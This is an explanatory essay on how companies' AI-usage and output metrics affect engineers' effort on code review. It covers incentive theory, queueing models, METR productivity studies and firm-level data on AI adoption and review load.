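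Incentives differ in how much AI use they encourage. Amazon had a target for 80% of its developers to use AI every week. A developer counts toward that target by using AI once a week, and gains nothing by using more tokens. A ranking keeps rewarding extra use, because developers can use more tokens to overtake others.

In 2025, Shopify, the e-commerce company, built the first token leaderboard that Gergely knows of. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, wanted to celebrate heavy users who were doing good work, and asked them what they were spending the money on. Gergely thinks these conversations would have exposed anyone wasting tokens for show. The company later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also cuts off an engineer's access when spending suddenly jumps, until the engineer confirms the jump was deliberate. The account of how well the leaderboard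 worked comes largely from Thawar, who ran it.

Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, has given a different reason for asking staff in the company's performance reviews how they used AI. *Shopify CEO* (Southern, 2026) reports that he later said the answers had not mattered, because the question itself can give a company a reputation to live up to. This is a plausible way to spread a habit, but it relies on employees taking the question seriously, and those who do cannot know that their answers will be ignored.

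Shopify has tried to avoid wasteful token use, but some of its employees apparently still leave the checking of AI output to colleagues. In September 2026 Lütke complained about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that some employees produce and others then have to review.

Managers also defend the counts with the argument in Amazon's memo that outcomes take time. It may not be clear for a year whether a rewritten payment system was worth building, and by then the engineers will have had their appraisals and the market will have changed. A count is available within days, so anyone who objects to the counts has to suggest an alternative that managers could use as quickly.

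### Why asking engineers is a poor substitute

METR's best-known experiment is a good reason not to rely instead on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and had them list a total of 246 tasks on their own projects. It then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet they believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

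METR (2026) gives a wide confidence interval, from 2% to 39% longer, so the true slowdown may have been slight. But the 20% speedup the developers reported is well outside that range, and they were not trying to impress a manager. Someone whose bonus depends on AI-driven impact has an additional reason to give a high figure.

The slowdown finding is out of date, as it concerns the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a larger experiment that August, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and the results suggested a speedup. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect on speed.

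METR did not regard these as reliable figures for the current effect of AI, because developers had become unwilling to work without it. Some declined to take part, and METR's lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off others. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The experiment missed many of the tasks on which AI saved the most time, so METR thought the true speedup was probably larger than its estimate. Tasks had also become difficult to time, because people worked on something else while an agent ran.

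Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that presented METR's update as new research showing an 18% productivity boost. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, found speedups from 5% to 25% depending on the context. For one estimate, 20%, the author deliberately chose values that favour a large effect, to explore how much the missing tasks might matter.

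In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question, so respondents did not think all the extra speed produced valuable work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been.

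Studies of AI and productivity also disagree because they measure different things. In their evidence review *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) compare field experiments in which developers completed 26% more tasks a week with METR's finding of a 19% slowdown and with team data in which code-review time rose by 441%. They argue that these results are compatible because the studies differ in measurement method, scope and duration. For example, a developer can finish more tasks while the team spends far longer reviewing them. Michels and colleagues also suggest that AI's gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse on mature code, but no study in their review was designed to test this.

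### What the counts imply about checking

There is strong evidence that companies count output and AI usage. Some have also clearly rewarded results achieved with AI, since Ring confirmed its promotion rule and several outlets reported the wording of Meta's memo. The evidence that companies reward usage itself is weaker and comes mostly from individual employees who told reporters about pressure from their superiors.

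The claim that these companies value checking less is an inference, and some of the same evidence counts against it. Amazon's memo lists reviews among the throughput metrics the company has used, so at least one large company counts them. In its memo, Meta offered credit for using AI to improve a team's performance, and an engineer who teaches colleagues to catch an agent's mistakes could reasonably claim that credit. Rewarding output also does not necessarily reduce the reward for reviewing, unless the two compete for a fixed number of promotions or a fixed bonus pool.

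Companies may still reward authors more than reviewers. Counting reviews does not reward care, and an appraisal based on evidence of output favors someone who can point to a finished feature. Such an appraisal would have been less favorable to the engineer in the LeadDev account who stopped the authentication flow.

The closest evidence to a direct link between these incentives and careless work is a remark a Meta developer made to Gergely. The developer said that some outages appeared to come from careless AI code generation, and that the person behind one of them seemed more concerned with producing huge amounts of code than with quality. The developer was guessing at a colleague's motives, and the colleague may have been careless for some other reason.

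## How rewarding output draws effort away from checking

The Meta developer guessed that a colleague had put volume ahead of quality, and many people would assume that the company's rewards had encouraged it. Management theorists had a name for this problem long before coding agents existed, taken from Kerr (1975), *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*. Kerr begins the 1995 update by observing that monkeys, rats and people all try to find out what earns a reward, then do those things, or at least pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". The Amazon staff who ran AI on trivial tasks to climb a ranking are an example of such pretending.

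In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) counter that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do it. A software company could argue, for example, that its engineers already care about catching errors and need incentives only for shipping. Whether that policy is wise depends on how much the engineers care about catching errors.

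Goodhart's law is related to Kerr's idea and often confused with it. In the early 1970s central banks began setting money supply targets to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and national income had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he told a conference in Sydney that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line and based it on limited observation. The version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Strathern's, from 1997.

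Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. Kerr's folly is to reward the measured work while hoping that people will still do the rest. A company can have either problem without the other. If every merged pull request is useful, the count is still a good measure of output, but engineers may have made time for the extra ones by reviewing less. An engineer who splits one change into five makes the count less reliable without reviewing any less. Goodhart adds that whoever sets a target also wants to report success and may overlook manipulation. A director who has promised the board more AI use has the same reason not to scrutinize the token counts.

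### Two tasks and one measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled Kerr's problem mathematically. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can base pay only on what it can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect the teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills that the tests cover. Both could be right, because incentive pay affects what people attend to as well as how hard they work.

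The result depends on whether effort on one task makes the other more costly. If it does, a higher reward for the measured task draws effort out of the unmeasured one. The employer cannot reward the unmeasured task directly, so the only way to encourage it through pay is to reward the measured task less. With two tasks, of which the employer can measure only the first, the best rate of reward is

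α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ describe how steeply each task's cost to the worker rises, and *C*₁₂ is how much effort on one task adds to the cost of doing more of the other. The denominator accounts for risk, where *r* is the worker's dislike of it and σ² is the random error in the measure. When the tasks compete, *C*₁₂ is positive and the numerator is smaller than *B*₁. The numerator can fall to zero, so the best reward for a valuable task can be zero even when the employer measures it perfectly. When the tasks help each other, *C*₁₂ is negative and the employer should reward the measured one more.

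Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that paying a bonus can be worse than paying none. In their example, a builder is remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. If the builder can move effort freely between the two and is offered any bonus for finishing on time, the builder will put all of it into speed. The owner does better by paying a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will willingly do a certain amount of work without an incentive, and that within that amount they don't mind which task they do. Builders who worked only for a bonus would do nothing for a fixed wage.

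### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An engineer puts effort *p* into production and *c* into checking, and this effort costs the engineer

*p*²/2 + *c*²/2 + *gpc*.

The squares make each extra hour of a task harder than the last. The *gpc* term makes the tasks compete, because the more the engineer produces, the more an hour of checking costs. The strength of the competition, *g*, is between 0 and 1. The company pays *b* per unit of production and nothing for checking, but the engineer has a motive of their own to check, worth *m* per unit. It might be pride, or the wish not to be woken by an outage. The engineer therefore chooses *p* and *c* to maximise

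*bp* + *mc* − *p*²/2 − *c*²/2 − *gpc*.

At the best choice, a little more of either task brings in exactly what it costs, so *b* = *p* + *gc* and *m* = *c* + *gp*. Putting *p* = *b* − *gc* into the second equation gives *m* = *c* + *gb* − *g*²*c*, and therefore

*c* = (*m* − *gb*)/(1 − *g*²).

The same steps give *p* = (*b* − *gm*)/(1 − *g*²). The table uses *m* = 10 and *g* = 0.5.

| Reward *b* | Production *p* | Checking *c* | *p* × *c* |
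|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 44 |
| 16 | 14.7 | 2.7 | 39 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

A manager who sees only production would conclude that raising the reward from 10 to 20 had tripled output. The last column shows what the company gains if unchecked code is worth nothing. On that assumption, raising the reward to 20 eliminates that gain, and a reward of 12.5 would have been best for the company.

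Unchecked code is rarely worthless, so suppose instead that each unit of production and each unit of checking is worth 20 to the company. For an engineer who doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula then reduces to *b* = *B*₁ − *gB*₂, which is 10. Even then, the company should pay the engineer only half of what each unit of production is worth to it.

Checking stops once the reward for output, *b*, reaches *m*/*g*, which is 20 here. An engineer with twice the motive to check, *m*, would not stop until the reward reached 40. If the tasks did not compete (*g* = 0), checking would stay at 10 whatever the company paid for output.

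Reviewing and writing code clearly compete for hours in any given week. The tradeoff is less clear over a year or two, because engineers who review learn more of the code and may write faster as a result. That would lower *g*, perhaps below zero, but only for engineers who stay long enough to benefit and who look that far ahead.

### What AI does to the reward

Now suppose the reward is 10 and the company buys a coding agent that doubles what an engineer can produce in an hour. The company still gives the same credit for each merged pull request, so an hour of production earns twice as much credit as before. This raises *b* in the formula from 10 to 20, and checking falls from 6.7 to 0. The company has not changed any policy, and its managers may value checking as much as before.

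Other parts of the formula could change too. If AI also doubles the number of errors an engineer can catch in an hour, and the engineer's motive is to catch errors, then *m* doubles along with *b* and checking rises to 13.3. An agent that runs unattended may also leave time to read a colleague's pull request, which lowers *g*. With *g* at 0.25, doubling the reward leaves checking at 5.3, not far below where it started. If managers come to expect twice as many pull requests for the same bonus, an hour of production earns what it did before. AI draws effort away from checking when it speeds up production more than checking and the company is slow to change what it pays for.

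Checking can also disappear at a company that has no output metrics. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system, or give it to the AI and verify the result. A worker who finds an error has to redo the task. In the paper's illustrative figures, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. In the model, handing over the task without checking therefore lowers the success rate by ten percentage points, while catching every AI error would raise it to 91%. The worker would have to catch about 38% of the errors to match the success rate of working by hand.

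Workers who fall short of that may still choose to delegate, because it saves them effort and the institution bears many of the consequences of failure. Huang and colleagues show that behaviour changes abruptly, so workers who are almost equally good at verifying can make quite different choices. AI makes strong verifiers more valuable and some other workers less valuable. This is a mathematical result, so it doesn't show how many workplaces are like this. But unchecked AI output is not in itself evidence against productivity metrics, since workers who bear few of the consequences of errors have a reason to skip checking even without such metrics.

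### Evidence from factories and journals

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment that closely fits the multitask model. The 126 workers made GPS devices, alarms and clocks at five firms in Fujian, in south-eastern China. The firms inspected quality only lightly and did not trace faulty items to individual workers, but the researchers hired inspectors who secretly traced them. When workers could earn a quantity bonus worth about 40% of base pay, they produced 16.2% more per hour and their defect rate rose by 72.4%.

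Most of this came from workers on a flat hourly wage, whose output rose by 29% and whose defect rate rose by 97%. Those already on piece rates produced only 3.7% more, with no statistically significant rise in defects, probably because they had been working near their limits. The contrast remained in Hong and colleagues' 2018 published version. Salaried engineers seem more like the flat-wage workers, but at a company that has long promoted people for what they ship, a new output metric may add little pressure.

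A letter of encouragement that offered no money also raised productivity, by 9%. A dashboard could therefore affect what people work on even if the company promises, as Amazon did, that it won't count in performance reviews.

Most earlier studies had found little or no trade-off between quantity and quality. Hong and colleagues think this is because employers in those studies could usually observe quality. One study found no trade-off at a factory that also took part in Hong and colleagues' experiment, but it looked at tasks whose quality management could observe. Another looked at workers who fitted car windscreens. They earned a piece rate but had to refit any faulty windscreen at their own expense.

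Of these studies, the closest to code review is an experiment on peer review. In *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) randomly assigned 1,500 referees at an economics journal to four groups and paid one group $100 for submitting a report within four weeks. They found that the money made referees faster but had little or no effect on the quality of their reports. Hong and colleagues point out, in support of their own explanation, that the referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, while their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

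Code review falls between these cases. The approval carries the reviewer's name, as a referee's recommendation to the editor does, but nobody can see how carefully the reviewer read the code. From the theory, we would therefore expect reviewers under pressure to keep approving pull requests but read them less closely.

### How much engineers want to check

The argument now depends on *m*, the engineer's own motive to check. Houck's figure that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review comes from *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Houck co-wrote. In it, 484 Microsoft developers in India and the United States reported how they had spent the previous week and how they would divide an ideal one.

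Developers wanted to spend slightly more of their week reviewing (7%) than they reported actually spending (about 5%), so the low 7% figure doesn't show that they dislike it. They also wanted more time for mentoring and documentation, and less for debugging. Kumar and colleagues suggest that developers would rather prevent problems than fix them. These preferences are some evidence that *m* is above zero.

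In their ideal week, developers would raise coding from about 11% of their time to 20%, and designing new systems from about 6% to 15%. Most would apparently rather spend a free hour building something than reviewing it. Developers who did more reviewing than they wanted were slightly less satisfied. An extra tenth of the week on review went with a drop of about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. The analysis covered 16 activities, so a result this weak could be due to chance.

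Only 8% of invited developers completed the survey, in the summer of 2024, before coding agents were common. Developers in the later survey by Newman and colleagues typically spent at least twice the ideal 7% of their week on review. The two surveys used different questions, but together they suggest that developers are motivated to review for the first few hours a week and less so after that. The worked example treats *m* as constant, so it probably overstates engineers' willingness to do the extra checking that AI creates.

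Interviews in *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) suggest what the motive consists of. One engineer described "doing the right thing" and wanting recognition for his standards. Engineers also felt answerable to their teams for the quality of their code, which worked like a social contract when colleagues reviewed it. When a language model reviewed it, they answered only to their own standards. Suppose that colleagues account for 4 of the 10 units of *m*. At a reward of 10, losing that 40% of the motive would cut checking by 80%, from 6.7 to 1.3. The split is invented. These engineers were also talking about care for their own code, so reviewers may feel differently about other people's.

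Engineers who have to repair their own failures are in the same position as the windscreen fitters, which should raise *m*. This does more to protect checking by authors than checking by reviewers, because the person called at night is often not the one who approved the change. Reviewers may also read a colleague's code properly because they want the same treatment when their own code is reviewed. But *Engagement in Code Review* found that engineers also value harmony with their peers, and someone who wants to keep the peace may let a doubtful change through.

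A stronger motive may not produce better checking, either. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment that offered human raters a bonus for accuracy. Without AI assistance, they were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. When they had AI assistance, the bonus did not make them rely on it any less. In the formula, *c* is effort, but a company needs caught errors, and the raters may already have been trying as hard as they usefully could.

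The multitask model also assumes that pay follows what the employer can measure, but people decide promotions and can consider other things. A manager who knows that someone's reviews are excellent can reward that person, which has the same effect as a higher *m*. This is probably the best reason to doubt that a crude dashboard does much harm. But people can overlook prevention too. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) found that most organisations rewarded people who rescued troubled projects over those who prevented the trouble. The rescuers rose to senior positions and tended to favour others like themselves. A promotion committee made up of such people could undervalue checking even without a metric.

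### The capability trap

The multitask model describes a single choice. Repenning and Sterman use more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to explain how a series of such choices can make an organisation steadily worse at its work. In their account, output depends on the hours people work and on the capability of the process, meaning the usable output each hour yields. Capability grows with maintenance, training and improvement, and decays without them.

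The trap begins when output falls short of a target and managers press for more. People first work longer. When they run out of hours, they skip maintenance and training, and output rises at once because that time goes into production. Capability does not fall immediately, so the shortcut seems harmless for a while. Then machines start to break down, repairs take up time, and output drops below the target again. Managers press harder, and people cut whatever maintenance is left.

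Code review fits this sequence fairly well. Suppose a team moves ten hours a week from review to new features. For two months it gains ten hours a week. Then the faults that reviewers would have caught begin to take 15 hours a week to repair. The team now has five fewer hours a week than when it started, but the same targets, and the easiest way to recover the time is to cut the remaining review. If repairs had taken only five hours a week, the team would have been right to cut review. A company is in the trap only if checking saved more time than it took, and we can't assume it did, because so few review comments concern defects.

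Managers in the trap tend to learn the wrong lesson from applying pressure. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who needs six more hours of work a week from each employee and pressures them to work harder. The employees gain two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by cutting training and improvement. The manager sees a gain of six hours, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the benefit of the pressure by a factor of three. When output falls months later, it looks to the manager as if they are slacking again.

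Getting out is unpleasant because things get worse before they get better. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of a planned maintenance programme, but the average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. Du Pont chemical plants that adopted a similar programme cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs at 23 comparable plants without it rose by 7%. This was not a randomised trial, and keener managers may have joined first, but their enthusiasm alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

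Applying this theory to code review is an extension. *The Capability Trap*, a later conference abstract, notes that the theory originally concerned maintenance and process improvement in manufacturing, and extends it to health care and the collapse of a bridge in Minneapolis. Unlike maintenance at a refinery, much of code review consists of catching individual errors, which builds no lasting capability. The mentoring and the knowledge that reviewers gain are closer to maintenance, so the trap should damage those more. A coding agent that can repair faults in minutes would also weaken the cycle, because repairs would no longer take time away from checking.

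The trap is harder to notice when output is measured by counting pull requests, though. A refinery produces less when a pump breaks down, but when a careless change breaks a software product, the fix is another merged pull request, so the count goes up. Only a measure such as DORA's share of unplanned fixes would show that the team was spending its time on repairs.

### Predictions

If rewarding output draws effort away from checking, people who began reviewing less when a company increased the reward should review more again once the company drops it, even if the company never starts paying for review. The decline would continue without the reward if the volume of AI output alone had caused it.

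Checking should decline most where nobody can observe it. Approvals are recorded, so their number should stay steady, but reviewers should spend less time on each changed line and ask fewer questions. If reviewers who are short of time leave pull requests waiting but still read them as carefully as before, that would count against the incentive explanation.

The effect should also vary widely among engineers. In the formula, those with little motive of their own to check stop entirely while others continue, so checking should become concentrated among fewer people. Engineers who have to deal with the failures themselves should be among the last to stop. AI should reduce checking most on teams where it speeds up writing much more than reviewing, whether or not the metrics have changed.

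The capability trap also implies that output should rise before failures do. If a team cut its reviewing, kept its higher output for a year or two and had no more failures than before, that would be evidence that it had been checking too much.

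## How AI output outruns review capacity

Even at a company that rewards reviewers well, they can fall behind if pull requests arrive faster than they can read them. Review capacity is how much change people who understand the code can examine properly in a given time, and an agent that writes more code does not increase it. *What Will Replace Pull Requests* (2026) cites a GitHub figure of more than 17 million pull requests a month from coding agents in June 2026.

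*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half of them said developers were opening at least 25% more pull requests than before they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivery. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so stood to benefit from the second finding.

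CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, gave Kerner a reason for the growth besides faster coding. He said product managers used to discard weak ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive, but now "that gate is gone." If he is right, reviewers now also do some of the planning, since they may be the first to ask whether anybody needs the feature.

### Why a small increase can cause a long wait

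Suppose a team's reviewers can handle ten pull requests a day and eight arrive. The reviewers have time to spare, but pull requests still wait, because several may arrive at once and some take much longer than others. The simplest model of a queue assumes that requests arrive at random, that the time each one takes also varies at random, and that they all join a single line. The mean time from arrival to completion is then

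1/(capacity − arrivals).

With a capacity of 10 pull requests a day and 8 arrivals, the average pull request stays open for 1/(10 − 8) days, or half a day. Multiplying that time by the 8 daily arrivals gives an average of 4 pull requests open at any moment.

| Arrivals per day | Mean time to completion | Open pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
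| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |

Increasing arrivals by 19%, from 8 to 9.5, makes the wait four times as long. At 10 or more, the queue grows without limit because the reviewers have no slack to catch up after a bad day. A manager who acts before then can shorten the wait considerably with a small increase in capacity. With 9.5 arrivals, raising capacity from 10 to 11 cuts the wait from two days to 16 hours.

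A count of pull requests can understate the load on reviewers because a change that is sent back rejoins the queue. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. For a team that can handle ten rounds a day, that increase would raise arrivals from 8 to 8.9 rounds a day and nearly double the wait for each round, even with the same number of pull requests. The size of changes also varies by agent. In the sample in *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), pull requests from Anthropic's Claude Code were about eight times the median size of the others and waited longer for a first review.

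Faros AI, which sells analytics to software companies, compared data from 22,000 developers between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption. The median time in review was 441.5% higher when adoption was highest, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests*. In the example above, an increase from 8 pull requests a day to about 9.6 would lengthen reviews by the same proportion. A fairly modest increase in volume could therefore produce Faros's figure at organisations whose reviewers were already busy. The comparison also reflects anything else that changed between the two periods, such as layoffs, so it is weak evidence of how much of the delay AI caused.

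In practice no queue grows forever. Reviewers may work longer hours or read less carefully, authors may write less while they wait, and the company may move more people into reviewing. These responses affect checking very differently, and the formula does not show which to expect.

### How much of the extra code reaches users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the extra code from the editor to the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using Microsoft's internal records and traces in public projects to work out when each first used an AI tool.

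The researchers used a matched event study, which compares people who experienced an event with similar people who did not. They paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active over the preceding weeks and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Using developers from the year before reduced the risk that the comparison group was also using AI undetected. The researchers required a pull request on that date because people often pick up a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, and the comparison would otherwise attribute all of that work to the tool.

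The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, while an interactive agent edits files itself under the developer's supervision.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% |
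| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Agents that work unattended added further pull requests, equal to 72% of the developers' previous number. Demirer and colleagues did not estimate these agents' effect on releases, because the agents could not publish releases themselves.

The researchers ran the same comparison on two tools without AI to check that they were not measuring bursts of enthusiasm. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, became more active for some weeks and then returned to normal. Adopters of Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines, settled at about 23% more commits. Some of that increase may have come from Docker being useful, so 23 points is a cautious upper limit on how much of the 109% could come from enthusiasm rather than AI.

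Most of the drop from 741% to 20% happens before a colleague sees the code. Developers who wrote more than eight times as many lines opened only 1.65 times as many pull requests. That difference probably comes partly from developers checking the agent's attempts themselves and partly from wordier code. A colleague's review could account only for the later drop, from 65% to 20%.

Even there, review is not the only possible explanation. Someone also has to test a release, fit its parts together and decide when to publish it. A project that publishes every month may put more into each release instead of releasing more often. The release figure also excludes everyone who had published nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption, which was most of the sample, so the 65% and the 20% partly describe different people. The gain in releases also varied by tool, from about 29% for Claude Code to close to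 zero for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex.

App stores show a bottleneck even later, after software is released. About 100,000 new iPhone and iPad apps appeared in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month between 2023 and early 2025. Yet the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly level. Demirer and colleagues could not determine whether the extra apps were poor or whether users had too little attention to find them, a problem that more code reviewers would not have helped with.

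### The ceiling on output

The study's most quoted result is an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code and the human effort that comes later. This measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is high, a company with plenty of code can make do with little human effort later on. At zero, the company needs the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. A value of 0.25 is close to fixed proportions.

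In the model, each stage of production combines what the previous stage delivered with new effort, such as reviewing, coordinating and making design decisions. Suppose AI multiplies the incoming work by *A* while the human effort stays the same. The stage's output is then multiplied by

*G* = [*θA*^ρ + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity and *θ* is the weight of the incoming work. An elasticity of 0.25 makes ρ equal to −3. With equal weights, *θ* is one half and the formula becomes

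*G* = [½*A*⁻³ + ½]^(−1/3).

If AI doubles the incoming work, *A* is 2 and *G* is about 1.21, so the stage produces 21% more. Multiplying the work by ten raises output by just under 26%. As *A* grows without limit, *A*⁻³ approaches zero and *G* approaches the cube root of 2, about 1.26, so even unlimited AI output would increase the final product by only about 26%.

Equal weights are an illustration. When Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to their data, the incoming work had a weight of about 0.75, which puts the ceiling on the gain at a single stage at 59%. But code must pass through five more stages before release, and each reduces the gain. Applying the formula five times gives a ceiling of about 9% on the gain in releases, however much code AI writes.

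Interactive agents, at 20%, have already exceeded that ceiling. The researchers fitted the model only to autocomplete, which helps people write lines, whereas agents also help to assemble commits and pull requests. A tool that helps at a later stage avoids some of the losses. The researchers also fitted two parameters to just five figures, assumed that every stage has the same parameters, and described the model as highly stylised. It is reasonable to conclude that code and human effort are strong complements, but the exact value of 0.25 is much less certain, and it is not an estimate for code review in particular.

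The data also come from developers who adopted their tools by December 2025. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025, so reviewers probably receive more code now than these figures suggest.

The most important assumption for checking is that human effort at the later stages stays fixed. A company can exceed the limit by moving engineers from writing to reviewing. If the incentives described earlier were strong enough, it would not do this, or would even move engineers from reviewing to writing.

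### What companies did with their engineers

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the best evidence on what companies actually did. The two Harvard economists used data from Jellyfish, which sells a platform for analysing the activity of engineering teams. The platform combines code activity with tickets from Jira (a task-tracking program), calendars, staff information and records of AI use, so the economists could follow work from the first line of code to the closing of its ticket.

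Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on companies having adopted AI tools at different times. It compares the change at companies that have just adopted a tool with the change over the same months at companies that have not. The comparison is fair if both groups would have followed parallel trends without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended heavily on security checks, legal approval and small trials, which take longer at some companies for reasons that have little to do with growth. That is plausible, although an ambitious engineering department might also push for faster legal approval. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for confidential information but did not review its scientific content.

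The version of 14 November 2026 covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, with 445 million recorded events from January 2021 to August 2026. The software writer Chris Woodruff set out its results a few days later. After a firm adopted coding agents, as Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports, the changes were:

| Measure | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
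| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira tickets | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

Pull requests waited nearly 60% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself also took nearly 60% longer. The August version of the paper, with data only to March, found smaller increases in code and no significant increase in finished work. Agents improved a lot in the months between, which may explain the difference.

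These figures are better evidence of a review bottleneck than the ones from GitHub. Lines of code and pull requests rose by similar amounts, so little of the gain disappeared before review. Most of it disappeared between the pull request and the finished ticket, which is where the delays were. Woodruff interprets the gap as reviewers "catching things and sending them back". That must explain some of it, since Chen and Stratton found that a larger share of changes needed revision. But some of the extra pull requests may have been small conveniences that nobody had opened a ticket for, which would widen the gap even if reviewers caught nothing.

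According to the labour figures, people at the typical firm in this sample moved effort from output to checking after the firm adopted AI. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that companies using AI neglect checking. Every firm in the sample was a customer of a company that sells measurements of engineers' activity, so if dashboards regularly drove people away from reviewing, these firms should have been among the first to show it.

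Woodruff wrote in an essay that most teams facing large amounts of AI code let review become a formality. He based this on teams he had seen and on vendors' studies. After reading the paper later that week, he withdrew the remark and wrote that the typical firm responds "by reading harder".

Review labour rose by 43% and lines of code by 44%, so reviewers put about as much effort into each line as before. They also left more comments, which could mean that they read more closely or that there was more in the code to criticise.

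The labour estimates come from the economists' model because companies do not record how many hours their engineers spend reading each other's code. If all the extra reviewing time came out of coding, the estimates imply that engineers originally spent about half as long reviewing as coding. This is close to what Microsoft developers reported when Kumar and colleagues surveyed them in 2024, which was about 5% of their week on review and 11% on coding. One of the 20 practitioners interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents* (2026) described the same shift, saying that writing code had become effortless while reviewing took a lot of effort.

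The waiting times also suggest that the firms added review capacity. In the simple queue, if arrivals to a team with a capacity of 10 rose by 36%, from 7 to 9.5, the wait would become six times as long. The firms' approval times rose by only 56%. Without added capacity, an increase that small would mean their reviewers had been idle for half of the time they set aside for review, which seems much less likely.

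### What the bug reports leave open

Firms merged more code without a significant rise in reported bugs, and the estimated change in bugs was slightly negative. This counts against the prediction that errors will get through review once AI output strains reviewers. Two other studies had similar results. *Not All Agents Are Equal* examined agents' pull requests in public projects and found no decline in quality so far on its measures. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that merge and revert rates held steady even as the load on each reviewer roughly doubled, although automated review had overtaken human review in that study.

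Bug reports are a poor measure of serious harm, though. A misaligned button and a payment system outage can each produce one ticket, and the Jellyfish data don't record outages. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated code at their company, which now requires a senior engineer to approve any such code. This is only one account, compared with data from 655 firms, but outages are costly and rare, so a study that counts tickets could easily miss a change in them.

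The sample may also make the industry look better than it is. As Woodruff points out, a company that pays for engineering analytics probably manages its engineers more carefully than most. It may notice a growing review queue within a week, while another company would learn of it from customer complaints. This weakens any conclusion about companies in general, but it does less to defend the argument against metrics, because the most heavily measured engineers ended up doing more review.

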